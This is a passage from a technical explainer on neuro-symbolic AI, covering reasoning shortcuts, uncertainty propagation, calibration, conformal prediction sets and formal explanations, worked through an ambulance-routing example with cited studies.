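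Their main analysis assumes that each group gets its own name, so it leaves out networks that give two things the same label, for example by labeling pedestrians "red light" as well. Their algorithm can search for those too. The method needs explicit rules, and no known algorithm is fast on every set of rules. The number of possible mappings also grows very quickly with the number of labels. Two yes-or-no labels allow 4⁴ = 256, and three allow 8⁸, or almost 17 million. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool called countrss that estimates the number of shortcuts.

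After training, the most direct test is to compare the network's labels with the true ones. Where no true labels exist, developers can train several networks to high accuracy and compare their labels. If the networks disagree, the labels are ambiguous. The labels can still be wrong when the networks agree, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Remedies and what they cost

Labelling the intermediate facts is the most reliable remedy, and usually the most expensive. In the worst case, a flexible network can learn the right labels for the combinations it has seen and take shortcuts on the others, and 20 yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations. Large pretrained models could produce the labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models misjudge even basic concepts and would bring those errors into training.

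A few labelled examples can sometimes make a network's labels much more accurate. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), the network turns each image into a point in an abstract space. Each concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and the network labels a new image according to the prototypes near it. During training, the network must satisfy the rules and keep images close to the examples they resemble. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for the labels, which accounts for both missed and false detections, rose from 4% to 96% on one synthetic task and from 25% to 94% on another.

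Prototypes work if images of the same concept look alike to the network. Street scenes are harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report improvements on a benchmark of real driving images, but in Marconato and colleagues' comparison, neither prototypes nor full labelling removed every shortcut there.

Training on more varied tasks can also help. If the car's training had included emergencies, the swapped network would have failed in two rows of the table. Only three of the 26 shortcuts would remain, all of them mistakes about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is in the road. Adding emergencies requires a second set of training answers.

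Adding a second training task prevents misreadings only if it rules out the wrong readings that the first task allows. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could get both sums right while reading the digits as 3 + 6 and 1 + 4. Training on products as well rules this out, because 4 × 5 is 20 and 3 × 6 is 18, but a network that exchanges 4 and 5 would still get every sum and product in these examples right.

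Restricting what the network can see requires no extra labels. If one part of it received only the image of the traffic light and another only the image of the road, neither could react to the other's object, and the ordinary rule would leave no shortcut. But dividing the image this way is difficult. Developers need outlines of the objects, which are seldom available, or a second network to draw them, which makes errors of its own. The ambulance service has an easier task because its map already shows where each road is.

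Ensembles make the shortcuts visible but don't remove them. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains several networks to give the right answers while encouraging them to use different labels. When shown a pedestrian, some of the networks output "pedestrian" and others "red light", so the averaged confidence in both labels drops. The networks give green lights the same label, so confidence there stays high. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, but that still multiplies the computation needed to train and run the system. The diffusion model of van Krieken and colleagues gets similar or better results with a single network.

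The display can then show "Pedestrian or red light, cannot tell which", which is much better than a confident wrong label. Developers can also concentrate their labelling where confidence is low, so they need fewer labels.

### Checking a sample of labels

Whatever the training method, the people who run the system can measure how often its labels are wrong. Suppose the ambulance service picks 300 labels at random from those the network has produced in service, and crews establish the true state of each road. They find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

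0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If none of the 300 labels checked is wrong, the service can report with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because at any higher rate the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5%. With no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

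The figure is an average over all labels, so it can hide the errors that matter most. If 2% of the roads are flooded, a network that misses half of them can still have an overall error rate of 1%. A random sample of 300 would contain only about six flooded roads, and even if the network labelled all six correctly, its miss rate could still be as high as about 39%. The service should draw a separate sample of roads that crews found flooded and check how the network had labelled them.

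The arithmetic also assumes the labels are independent draws. Three hundred labels from one flight share the same light, camera and weather, so they provide much less evidence than 300 labels from different days. Someone who checks the labels by looking at the same images may also miss the dark water that the network missed.

The error rate applies only to the conditions in which the service drew the sample. Labels checked in summer are weak evidence of how accurate the network will be on a winter night, with a new camera or in a town with different road surfaces. Shortcuts make this worse, because a label based on the wrong feature can become wrong as soon as the conditions change. The service needs a new sample after each such change, and the display should not show the old error rate until it has one.

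### What "interpretable by design" requires

Developers often describe hybrid systems as interpretable by design, because anyone can trace an answer back through the rules to the labels. Marra and colleagues defend this description, but only if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and each symbol means the same thing in the network as it does in the rules.

The dispatcher's system meets the first condition for a choice between three routes, but it would not for a plan that coordinates 40 ambulances over a day, even if the log recorded every step. Shortcuts violate the second condition. A passenger in the car with the swapped labels can easily follow its reasoning, "red light, therefore stop", even when the car is stopping for a pedestrian.

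Marra and colleagues also see an advantage in keeping the rules explicit while the system runs. Some methods use the rules only during training, to penalize answers that break them. After training, the network produces answers on its own, so there is no derivation to display. A rule-based explanation would have to be reconstructed afterwards and might not match how the network reached its answer.

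The claim is defensible under these conditions, but the design alone cannot establish the second. The design gives people labels to check for errors, which a network that goes straight from image to answer does not. Whether those labels mean what their names suggest depends on the particular trained network, and can be established only with evidence such as a uniqueness proof for the rules or a check of sampled labels. A uniqueness proof covers only a network that gets the training answers right, so the service would want to check sampled labels even if it had a proof.

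## Carrying the uncertainty of perception through to the result

Some of a network's labels will be wrong, however carefully developers check them. The search in the ambulance example doesn't account for this because it rounds every label to true or false. If the network gave Weir Lane a 0.51 probability of being open instead of 0.90, the search would still return route A, even though the route as a whole would then be more likely blocked than open.

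### What rounding hides

Route A is usable only if all three of its roads are open. If the labels are independent of each other, the probabilities multiply:

route A fully open: 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.856

route B fully open: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980

Route A therefore has about a one in seven chance of being blocked, and route B one in fifty. If a blocked route adds p minutes to the journey, the expected times, meaning the averages over many such calls, are

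route A: 12 + 0.144p

route B: 15 + 0.020p

Route B has a lower expected time than route A once p exceeds about 24 minutes. If the crew meets the water after t minutes, drives back and takes route B, then p = 2t + 3. So B is better on average only if the flood is more than about ten and a half minutes along the 12-minute route. Route C's expected time is 9 + 0.93p, the lowest of the three when p is under 4 minutes. The rounded search returns A in all these cases.

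The ambulance service may care more about reaching the patient within 20 minutes than about the average time. If p is more than 8, route A meets that goal 86% of the time and route B 98%, so B is better for that goal even where A has the lower expected time.

Rounding causes larger errors on long routes. A route of 20 roads, each open with probability 0.97, is fully open only 54% of the time, but a search on rounded labels treats it as certain to be open. An ordinary route planner can find the route most likely to be open in a single search if each road's length is replaced with −log(probability open), because the shortest route is then the one with the highest product of probabilities.

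### When roads flood together

These figures assume independence, which is doubtful for roads beside the same river. Several labels can also be wrong at once, because glare on one image affects every road in it.

Suppose the closures on each route overlap as much as the probabilities allow, so that whenever Station Road floods, Park Street and Weir Lane are already under water. Route A is then blocked 10% of the time and route B 1%, and B is better only if p exceeds 33 minutes. If closures on the same route never coincide, A is blocked 15% of the time and B 2%, and the threshold falls to 23 minutes. If the pattern can differ between the routes, the threshold can be anywhere from 21 to 38 minutes. A designer can calculate these limits without knowing how the closures are related. Route A is better when p is 20 minutes and route B when p is 50, whatever that relationship is.

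Correlation also makes the fallback less reliable. Routes A and B are both blocked in about one call in 350 if the labels are independent, but in one call in 100 if floods overlap completely across both routes.

### Ways to take the doubt into account

A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to all the labels. The six labels in the example allow 2⁶ = 64 worlds. van Krieken and colleagues give the standard formula for the probability of a result y:

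P(y) = Σ P(c) × [the search returns y in world c]

The sum runs over all worlds c, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. With independent labels, route A is the fastest open route with probability 79.6%, B with 13.2% and C with 7.0%, and no route is open in 0.3% of cases. These figures should not be used as a recommendation, because with p at 30 minutes, route B has the lowest expected time even though it has only a 13% chance of being the fastest.

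The number of worlds doubles with each yes-or-no label, and 30 labels allow more than a billion. Marra and colleagues note that computing the exact sum is a #P-hard counting problem, for which no known method is fast in general. A program can compile the rules into a circuit that makes repeated sums quick, but the circuit may become exponentially large. Other methods compute lower and upper bounds and tighten them until time runs out. In the example, the most likely world alone puts the probability that A is the fastest open route at 78% or more. Adding the next two worlds, one with Weir Lane flooded and one with the underpass open, puts the probability between 78% and 85.5%.

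Sampling uses a random selection of worlds instead. A program draws each road as open or flooded according to its probability, runs the search on that map, and repeats. With 1,000 draws, the estimated chance that route A is open will usually be within about 2 percentage points of the exact figure, and with 100 draws within about 7. The number of draws needed for this precision does not depend on the number of labels. Each draw needs its own search, so if a search takes one minute, 1,000 draws take almost 17 hours on one machine. If the network can generate all the labels jointly, as van Krieken and colleagues' diffusion model does, the draws also reflect correlated flooding.

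Averaging the travel times from these searches would underestimate how long the dispatcher's route will take. In each draw, the search chooses a route with full knowledge of which roads are open, so the average over draws with an open route is 12.2 minutes. The dispatcher has to choose without that knowledge, and with p at 20 the best they can do on average is 14.9 minutes. (Picking the best of many noisy estimates gives similarly optimistic results.) The remedy is to collect the routes that the searches return and time each of them on every sampled map.

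Worst-case search, also called robust optimisation, picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad across the errors the designer considers possible, regardless of how likely each error is. Suppose the designer treats every label with a probability below 0.95 as doubtful, which here means Weir Lane and the underpass. The worst times are then 12 + p for A, 15 for B and 9 + p for C, so the search picks B whenever p exceeds 6 minutes. This is much more cautious than using the expected times, which gave a threshold of 24 minutes. More caution can backfire. If all six labels count as doubtful, any route can be blocked, so the search picks C, which has the smallest worst case (9 + p) but is almost certainly flooded.

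The version that needs the least computation marks every doubtful road as flooded and runs one ordinary search for the fastest route that avoids them all. A less cautious version allows for only a few errors at once. With up to three errors among 40 labels, there are 10,701 cases to guard against. Specialised methods avoid checking each one, but the problem can still be much harder than the original search.

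Sensitivity analysis reverses one label at a time and runs the search again. On its own, this shows which labels the answer depends on. Multiplying the chance that each label is wrong by the minutes lost if it is wrong also shows which one to check first. With p at 20:

| Label | Chance it is wrong | Answer if it is wrong | Average loss from taking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weir Lane open | 10% | B | 1.7 minutes |
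| Park Street open | 3% | B | 0.5 minutes |
| Station Road open | 2% | B | 0.3 minutes |
| Underpass flooded | 7% | C | 0.2 minutes |
| Either road on route B open | 1% each | A, unchanged | none |

The underpass has the second most doubtful label, but checking it would save less time than checking any road on route A, so the first screen should name Weir Lane. The method needs one extra search per label, and it misses changes that require two errors. In the example, a patient becomes unreachable only if a label on route A and a label on route B are both wrong.

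| Method | Searches, 6 labels | Searches, 30 labels | What the dispatcher can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible worlds, one by one | 64 | over 1 billion | exact probability of each result |
| Sampling | 1,000 | 1,000 | approximate probabilities and average times |
| Worst case, doubtful roads closed | 1 | 1 | a route that avoids every doubtful road |
| Reversing one label at a time | 7 | 31 | which label to check |

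The last two methods are the most practical for a dispatcher with seconds to decide, and a computer can run both before the call ends. A network engineer with 20 minutes has time for sampling as well.

### Calibration

All these methods except the worst-case search rely directly on the network's probabilities, and small errors in those probabilities can change the answer. With p at 20, route B ranks above route A if the probability that Weir Lane is open falls from 0.90 to just under 0.873.

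A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its labels are true. For example, 90% of the roads it labels open with probability 0.90 should be open. Hullman and colleagues explain that calibrated probabilities are useful because people who weigh errors differently can each apply them to their own decision. Most networks produce scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but nothing in how the scores are computed makes them match the real frequencies. Developers commonly correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant fitted on examples kept out of training.

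Calibration is easy to define but hard to verify. To distinguish 0.87 from 0.90 with reasonable confidence, the ambulance service would have to check about 400 roads that the network had labelled open at about 0.90. Calibration also holds only on average. A network can be overconfident at night and underconfident by day and still pass the test, and one that has learned a reasoning shortcut can give probabilities near 1 to labels that are systematically wrong. A calibrated network can also be uninformative. If 97% of roads are open, a network that gives every road a probability of 0.97 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the dispatcher tell open roads from blocked ones.

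### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate the designer chooses, such as 90%, even if the network's scores are not calibrated. In an invented example, a network classifies roads as dry, under shallow water or under deep water. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Collect examples with known true labels that the network did not see in training, say 99 roads.
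2. Give each road a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its true label. A high score means the network did badly on that road.
3. Sort the scores and find the threshold. For n roads and a permitted error rate α, it is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new road, include every label whose score is at most 0.70, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

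If the network gives a new road 0.50 for dry, 0.35 for shallow and 0.15 for deep, the set is "dry or shallow". The guarantee assumes that the new road comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label.

The 90% guarantee requires the new road and the calibration roads to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Roads sampled in a dry summer are not exchangeable with roads during a flood. The 90% is also an average over roads and over possible calibration samples. If a fifth of the images come from night flights, the sets could contain the true label 98% of the time by day and only 58% at night, and the average would still be 90%. Hullman and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each individual case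 is impossible without further assumptions about the data. They also note that even applied researchers have misdescribed the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Guarantees for groups fixed in advance, such as night images, are possible but need more data. A screen should therefore not show 90% as the chance that Weir Lane's condition is in the set.

In a hybrid system, a guarantee for each label is not enough, because a route depends on several labels. If each set misses the true label 5% of the time, the guarantee for all three roads on route A together is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. For a plan that depends on 20 labels, the same calculation gives 0%. The designer can lower the error rate for each label, which makes the sets larger, or calibrate on whole routes instead of single roads.

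The sets suit worst-case search, which can treat a road as doubtful whenever its set includes "deep water". Hullman and colleagues cite a result that such sets are optimal for people who want to guard against the worst case. Anyone else would find it useful to know which label in a set is the most credible, and the set does not show this.

### How people use prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the network's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal set that contained the right answer about as often as the three labels did. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels (59.1%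 against 55.4% on the emotion task, for example), but they were not consistently faster.

The conformal sets varied in size with the network's uncertainty, but they were also shorter on average, at 1.7 to 2.5 labels, so the trial cannot separate the effect of varying size from that of shorter length. People did best when the set held a single label. They also chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage, which suggests they took the figure seriously. Even so, the network's first choice was more accurate than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks.

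The participants in that trial could ignore the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested what happens when people cannot. Their 2,751 participants sorted images into 16 categories. Some had to choose from the set, while others could also pick "Other" and enter a different label. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate across the full range of competitive settings, even though they could not answer correctly when the set left out the true label.

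That is an average, and it includes people whose decisions the restriction made worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harm if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. They offer a way to cap how often this happens and find that a lower cap reduces accuracy. A dispatcher who has just heard from a crew that a road is open could easily be harmed in this way, so confining dispatchers to the system's list would be hard to justify whatever the average.

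Giving people prediction sets can also lead to unequal outcomes between groups, according to *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Making the sets equally reliable for every group increased the inequality, while making them equally large reduced it. This may be because harder groups need larger sets to reach the same reliability, and larger sets help less. An ambulance service could see the same pattern between districts if its network recognizes narrow streets poorly.

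The experiment closest to a computed plan is a wildfire game. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people chose, step by step, which burning tile of a forest map to extinguish. A trained network scored every tile from 0 to 1, and the system offered only tiles scoring within a margin ε of the best. A small random boost to the other tiles' scores made the set of offered tiles change smoothly with ε. When ε is 0, the person can in effect only follow the network's top choice, and when ε is 1, they can choose any burning tile. At the best setting, around 0.1, people scored about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the network alone.

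These are not conformal sets, so nothing guarantees that the best tile is among those offered. The network was much better at the game than people were, and most of the 30% could have come from letting it play alone. People added the 2.3%, a small gain, but it shows that people choosing from a narrowed set of options can do better than either people or the network alone on a task with many steps. The researchers acknowledge that it is unknown whether this would hold outside a toy game.

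### Percentages, frequencies, ranges and outcomes

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared several displays directly. They divided 600 people into four groups, which saw no prediction, the top label with a percentage, the top ten labels with percentages, or a conformal set without percentages. Some of the images were blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, unlike anything in the network's training. On the easy ones among these, a single label with a percentage worked best, with 89.6% of answers correct, against 85.7% for ten labels and 79.5% for sets. The hard ones gave a different picture:

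| Hard distorted images | No prediction | One label with percentage | Ten labels with percentages | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets, about 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets, about 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In both rows, people who saw one label with a percentage did worse than people who saw no prediction. In the second row, people who saw ten labels did even worse, probably because the ten included the right answer only about 20% of the time. The sets avoided this harm, but with 91 labels they were no better than no prediction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be best in such cases. The displays differed in both length and percentages, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the percentages.

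When images come from conditions new to the network, the dispatcher's screen should therefore show the image and a warning that the conditions are unfamiliar, rather than only "open, 90%". People may well use the image. In two experiments with more than 600 people each, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues found that participants relied mainly on the image or text itself, and less on the prediction or its explanation (*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*).

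None of these experiments compared a percentage with a frequency such as "14 in 100", or with a range. Until someone tests these forms on computed plans, a designer can at least work out what information each one leaves out. The designer could present the choice between routes A and B in five ways when p is 20.

| Form | Route A | Route B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 14.9 minutes | 15.4 minutes | the times that can actually occur |
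| Percentage | 86% likely to be open | 98% likely to be open | how much time a blocked road costs |
| Frequency | blocked in 14 of 100 such calls | blocked in 2 of 100 | how much time a blocked road costs |
| Range | 12 to 32 minutes | 15 to 35 minutes | how likely the longer time is |
| Outcomes | 12 minutes, but 32 in 14 of 100 such calls | 15 minutes, but 35 in 2 of 100 | nothing needed for the choice |

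The range is the most misleading form because route A looks better at both ends, and would still look better with p at 30, when route B has the lower average. The last form takes longer to read but contains both the times and their chances, so it is the most reasonable to try first. The chances for both routes should use the same denominator, because "1 in 7" and "1 in 50" are harder to compare than "14 in 100" and "2 in 100".

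Asking dispatchers which form they prefer is unlikely to settle which one to use. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to keep their display, and the amounts were roughly equal for all three kinds of prediction, despite the large differences in accuracy on hard images.

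## Explaining which facts and rules force the result

The dispatcher's first screen lists four of the network's six labels as the facts the answer depends on: three roads are open and the underpass is flooded. A person can pick these out by eye when there are only three routes, but with hundreds of labels a program has to do it, and it needs an exact definition of what to look for.

### Finding a sufficient reason by deletion

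A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the result whatever the other facts are, and that loses this guarantee if any one of its facts is left out. Researchers call it an abductive explanation. Let v₁ to vₙ be the labels that the network gave, c the result of the search, and κ(x) the result that the search would return for any other labels x. A set R of labels is sufficient if

for every possible x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in R, then κ(x) = c.

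It is a sufficient reason if no smaller set within R also has this property.

A solver can find a sufficient reason for the result "the fastest open route takes 12 minutes" by testing for contradictions. In this example, route B's two roads are Mill Road and Church Street.

1. Take the problem model as given and add the claim that the result is false.
2. Add all six labels. The solver finds a contradiction, because the labels do make 12 minutes the fastest time.
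3. Remove one label, so that the road may be either open or flooded, and run the solver again. If the contradiction remains, leave the label out for good. If it disappears, put the label back.
4. Do the same for every other label.

| Label removed | Could the result now be false? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Road open | no, route A still takes 12 minutes and route B is never faster | leave out |
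| Church Street open | no, for the same reason | leave out |
| Station Road open | yes, if it is flooded, route A is closed | put back |
| Park Street open | yes, likewise | put back |
| Weir Lane open | yes, likewise | put back |
| Underpass flooded | yes, if it is open, route C takes 9 minutes | put back |

The four labels that remain are the sufficient reason. One pass is enough, because a label that was necessary when more labels were present is still necessary when there are fewer. Six labels therefore take seven solver runs. A run counts as a contradiction only if the solver completes the proof, so if the solver runs out of time, the program has to keep the label. The final set is then still sufficient, but it may contain an unnecessary label.

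The reason for a result depends on how the designer words the result. The statement "No route takes less than 12 minutes" needs only one label, "underpass flooded", because only route C could be faster. A dispatcher who wonders whether the search missed a faster route therefore has only that label to check.

Deletion also finds dependence that reversing one label at a time misses. No single reversal makes the patient unreachable, so that test would suggest that the claim "there is an open route to the patient" doesn't depend on any label. Deletion returns either the three roads of route A or the two roads of route B, depending on the order in which it tries the labels.

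A result is at least as probable as any of its sufficient reasons. The 12-minute result is true only when all four facts behind it are true, so it has the same probability as those facts together, which is 79.6% with independent labels. The probability that some route is open is 99.7%, higher than the 98% probability that both of route B's roads are open, because A or C may be open when B is not.

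So far only labels could appear in the reason, because the procedure took the rules as given. A designer can make some rules removable too. The rule that ambulances cannot use flooded roads would then appear alongside the underpass's label, and a dispatcher with a high-clearance vehicle available would know which rule to question. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) lists finding mistakes in the problem formulation among the uses of such explanations. These explanations are better at exposing a wrong rule than a missing one. If the map lacks the bridge's weight limit, for example, no reason can include it.

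### Explaining the search first and the images second

A reason made of labels doesn't explain why the network chose those labels. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain both the result and the labels in two stages. The first stage finds a sufficient reason for the result of the search. The second takes only the labels in that reason and finds, for each one, a set of pixels that guarantees the label whatever the remaining pixels look like. This avoids computationally heavy work on the images for labels that the result doesn't need.

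One of their examples uses two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and asks whether the first is greater than the second. The network reads the digits one at a time, as a, b, c and x, y, z, and a rule checks whether

4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z.

The answer is no, and the first stage returns a = 0 and x = 1. The first number is at most 3 because a = 0, and the second is at least 4 because x = 1. The other four digits cannot change the answer, so the second stage examines only the images of a and x.

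Paul and colleagues prove that if neither stage's explanations contain anything unnecessary, the combined explanation does not either. The proof requires the network to label each part of the input using only that part's image, so it does not apply to a network that processes a whole aerial photograph at once. This requirement is different from the statistical independence that lets a designer multiply probabilities.

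The largest test used mazes based on the game Pac-Man. Each maze was an image of 5 × 5 cells containing a player, a flag and eight ghosts, and the system computed the length of the player's shortest ghost-free path to the flag. To explain why the path has at least a certain length, the first stage keeps the player and the flag and removes the ghosts one by one. If removing a ghost does not make the path shorter, the explanation does not need that ghost. On average, 17.8% of the cells remained, or between four and five of the 25.

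Paul and colleagues compared several ways of continuing from there. SHAP, a widely used feature-scoring method, estimates how much each pixel contributes to the output but offers no guarantees.

| Method | Cells involved | Pixels in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, guaranteed for any change to the other pixels | 17.8% | 16.2% | 8 minutes |
| Two stages, guaranteed only for images close to the original | 17.8% | 10.3% | 10 minutes |
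| Two stages, with SHAP in the second | 17.8% | 17.3% | 1 second |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid system | 100% | 4.6% | almost 21 hours |
| SHAP on a purely neural system | 100% | 70.4% | 5 minutes |

The 16.2% and 70.4% figures come from different systems as well as different methods, so the large gap between them may not be due to the methods alone. The purely neural system solved 89% of the test mazes, and the hybrid one solved all of them. The neural system was also too large for the formal method, so nobody knows how big a guaranteed explanation of it would be. An explanation's size is also a poor measure of its quality. The smallest explanations in the table were scattered over all 25 cells, and Paul and colleagues judged that they made no sense.

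The first stage produced almost all of the reduction in the mazes. Within the cells that mattered, the guaranteed explanation still covered 16.2 / 17.8 = 91% of the pixels. This suggests showing the dispatcher the complete cut-outs of the four decisive roads and skipping the second stage, which would take minutes and remove little.

The pixels in the explanation also depend on the order in which the program tries to delete them. If it works from the top of an image to the bottom, the pixels that remain are mostly in the lower half. Paul and colleagues therefore delete pixels near the edges and dark pixels first, which produces pictures that look more sensible. But this order reflects the researchers' expectation that the bright pixels in the middle matter. If the background alone would also have been enough to force the network's result, a picture made this way might not show it.

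The experiments used small, clean puzzles and had no human participants, so they do not show whether anyone would understand a result better or notice a wrong label sooner.

### Explaining that no solution exists

The same procedure explains why no solution exists. The program asserts that there is a solution, adds the requirements, and then goes through them one by one, deleting each requirement whose removal leaves the contradiction in place. The remaining requirements form a conflict set, which researchers call a minimal unsatisfiable subset. They cannot all be met together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest satisfiable.

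Suppose an ambulance service must assign three crews to a morning, an afternoon and a night shift, one crew to a shift. Crew 1 cannot work nights, crew 2 cannot work nights, and crew 3 must work the morning. No roster meets all these requirements. If the program treats "one crew to a shift" as fixed, the other three requirements form a conflict set, and dropping any one of them makes a roster possible.

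A smallest repair, or minimal correction set, is a set of requirements that the user can give up to make the problem solvable, with none given up needlessly. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses conflict sets to answer "Why is the task unsolvable?" and repairs to answer "How can I make the task solvable?" Conflict sets and repairs can be computed from each other, because a repair has to include at least one requirement from every conflict set.

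The solver treats facts and requirements alike, so the display should mark which items in a conflict set the user has the authority to change and which are observations that they can only check. For example, a network engineer can relax a limit, and Čyras and colleagues describe a reconfiguration that becomes possible once data may pass through more intermediate devices. A dispatcher can only check whether an underpass is dry.

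Conflict sets can be long. In an example from *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), a single request by the user clashes with eight constraints of the problem, and the reader still has to work out why these nine things are incompatible. A step-by-step explanation does that work. For the roster, it has two steps:

1. Crews 1 and 2 cannot work nights, so crew 3 has to work the night shift.
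2. Crew 3 must work the morning, and a crew works only one shift, which contradicts step 1.

In *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020) developed this approach for logic puzzles. To find a step, their program takes a fact that follows from what is already known, asserts the opposite, and reduces the resulting contradiction to a conflict set. It does this for many candidate facts, estimates the difficulty of each step with a cost function, and shows the easiest one. The new fact then counts as known, and the program looks for the next step. The user can zoom in on a step that is hard to follow. The program then assumes that the step's conclusion is false and shows, in smaller steps, how this leads to a contradiction.

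This takes many solver runs, often too many for large problems. In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) save time by starting from a proof that the solver records while it searches. The proof is meant for a checking program, so it contains long compound conditions and auxiliary variables that mean nothing to the user. Their method removes the steps about those variables and passes their reasons on to later steps. It then replaces the solver's internal conditions with the user's requirements and deletes steps that no later step depends on. They report that the method is up to 100 times faster and has a limited effect on the length of the explanation.

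### Impossible or not found in time

All these methods need a proof of impossibility. If the search merely ran out of time, there is no contradiction to reduce, and a list of "conflicting requirements" would be unfounded. Brandão, Canal and colleagues point out in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* that a planner can fail because the task has no solution, but also because of a time limit, a poor starting point or a poor heuristic.

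In one experiment, a planner had to move a robot's arm from above a table to below it and found no path. The program then restarted the planner from random first guesses, and one led to a solution. Telling the user after the first failure that the table made the movement impossible would have been false. If every restart fails, the program reports "Unfeasible or hard problem", which is vague but accurate.

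In another experiment, the planner found no way for the robot to reach a water tap. The program tried dropping different combinations of constraints and reported that the task would be feasible without the speed limit and with the target 15 centimetres away. Such a report is reliable about the easier task, because the planner has found a solution to it. The original task may still be possible, since the same planner can miss solutions.

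After a timeout, a display can show a rule change that gives a solution. For example, it could show a network engineer this message: "No configuration found in five minutes; one may exist. Allowing one more intermediate device gives a working configuration." This gives the engineer a usable option without claiming that the original rules make a configuration impossible, which the search has not established.

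Brandão and colleagues showed their explanations to 29 roboticists, who gave each type a median satisfaction score of 6 out of 7. They gave a median of 4 to the way their usual planners explained failure. The participants rated written examples and did not have to fix a failed plan, so the scores show only that they liked the explanations. One participant asked whether users should see a single explanation or all possible ones.

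### Choosing among several reasons

That question matters because a result can have several equally small reasons. Suppose later images show Park Street, Weir Lane, Mill Road and the underpass flooded, and the search proves that no route is open. Either of these sets is a sufficient reason:

- Park Street, Mill Road and the underpass are flooded.
- Weir Lane, Mill Road and the underpass are flooded.

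If the screen shows only the first explanation, the dispatcher may ask a crew to look at Park Street, hear that it is dry, and expect route A to reopen, but the route stays closed because of Weir Lane. The explanation was correct, but it made Park Street look like the only obstacle.

Repairs avoid this mistake because they account for every conflict. There are three possible repairs here: Mill Road open, the underpass open, or Park Street and Weir Lane both open. With so few roads, the screen can list what blocks each route: "A: Park Street and Weir Lane. B: Mill Road. C: the underpass."

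Larger problems can have too many sufficient reasons to list, but the program can still find the facts that all of them share. It removes each fact on its own from the full set and checks whether the result still follows. If the result no longer follows, every sufficient reason contains that fact. In the example, the screen can mark Mill Road and the underpass as essential because removing either one breaks the result. Park Street and Weir Lane are not essential, since either can replace the other.

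Which reason a program shows can also distort how certain a result looks. If the network labels Park Street flooded with probability 0.99 and Weir Lane with 0.60, a screen that mentions only Weir Lane makes the closure of route A look doubtful. If the labels are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4%. A program that can show only one reason should normally show the one whose facts are most probable.

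Deletion alone does not make this choice. In the binary-number example, the six digits contain five sufficient reasons, one with two digits and four with three. A program that tries deleting each digit from left to right, starting with the first number, leaves b = 0, x = 1 and z = 1. This reason is sufficient because the first number is then at most 101 and the second at least 101, but it is much harder to follow than "the first digits are 0 and 1". Paul and colleagues avoid the problem with a program that searches for the reason with the fewest facts, which generally takes more computation than deletion.

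But an explanation with more parts is sometimes easier to understand. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) show two explanations of the same sudoku cell. One uses four known digits and three rules, and the other uses eight known digits and one rule. The second has more parts but is easier to understand, because the reader only has to look for the missing digit in one row, column or block.

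They then let 30 people choose between pairs of explanations and trained a program on each person's choices. After 10 pairs, participants still preferred the smallest explanations to the personalised ones, by 52% to 25%. After 30 pairs, they chose the personalised ones 70.7% of the time. The whole session took 45 to 90 minutes, mostly because the evaluation needed many comparisons.

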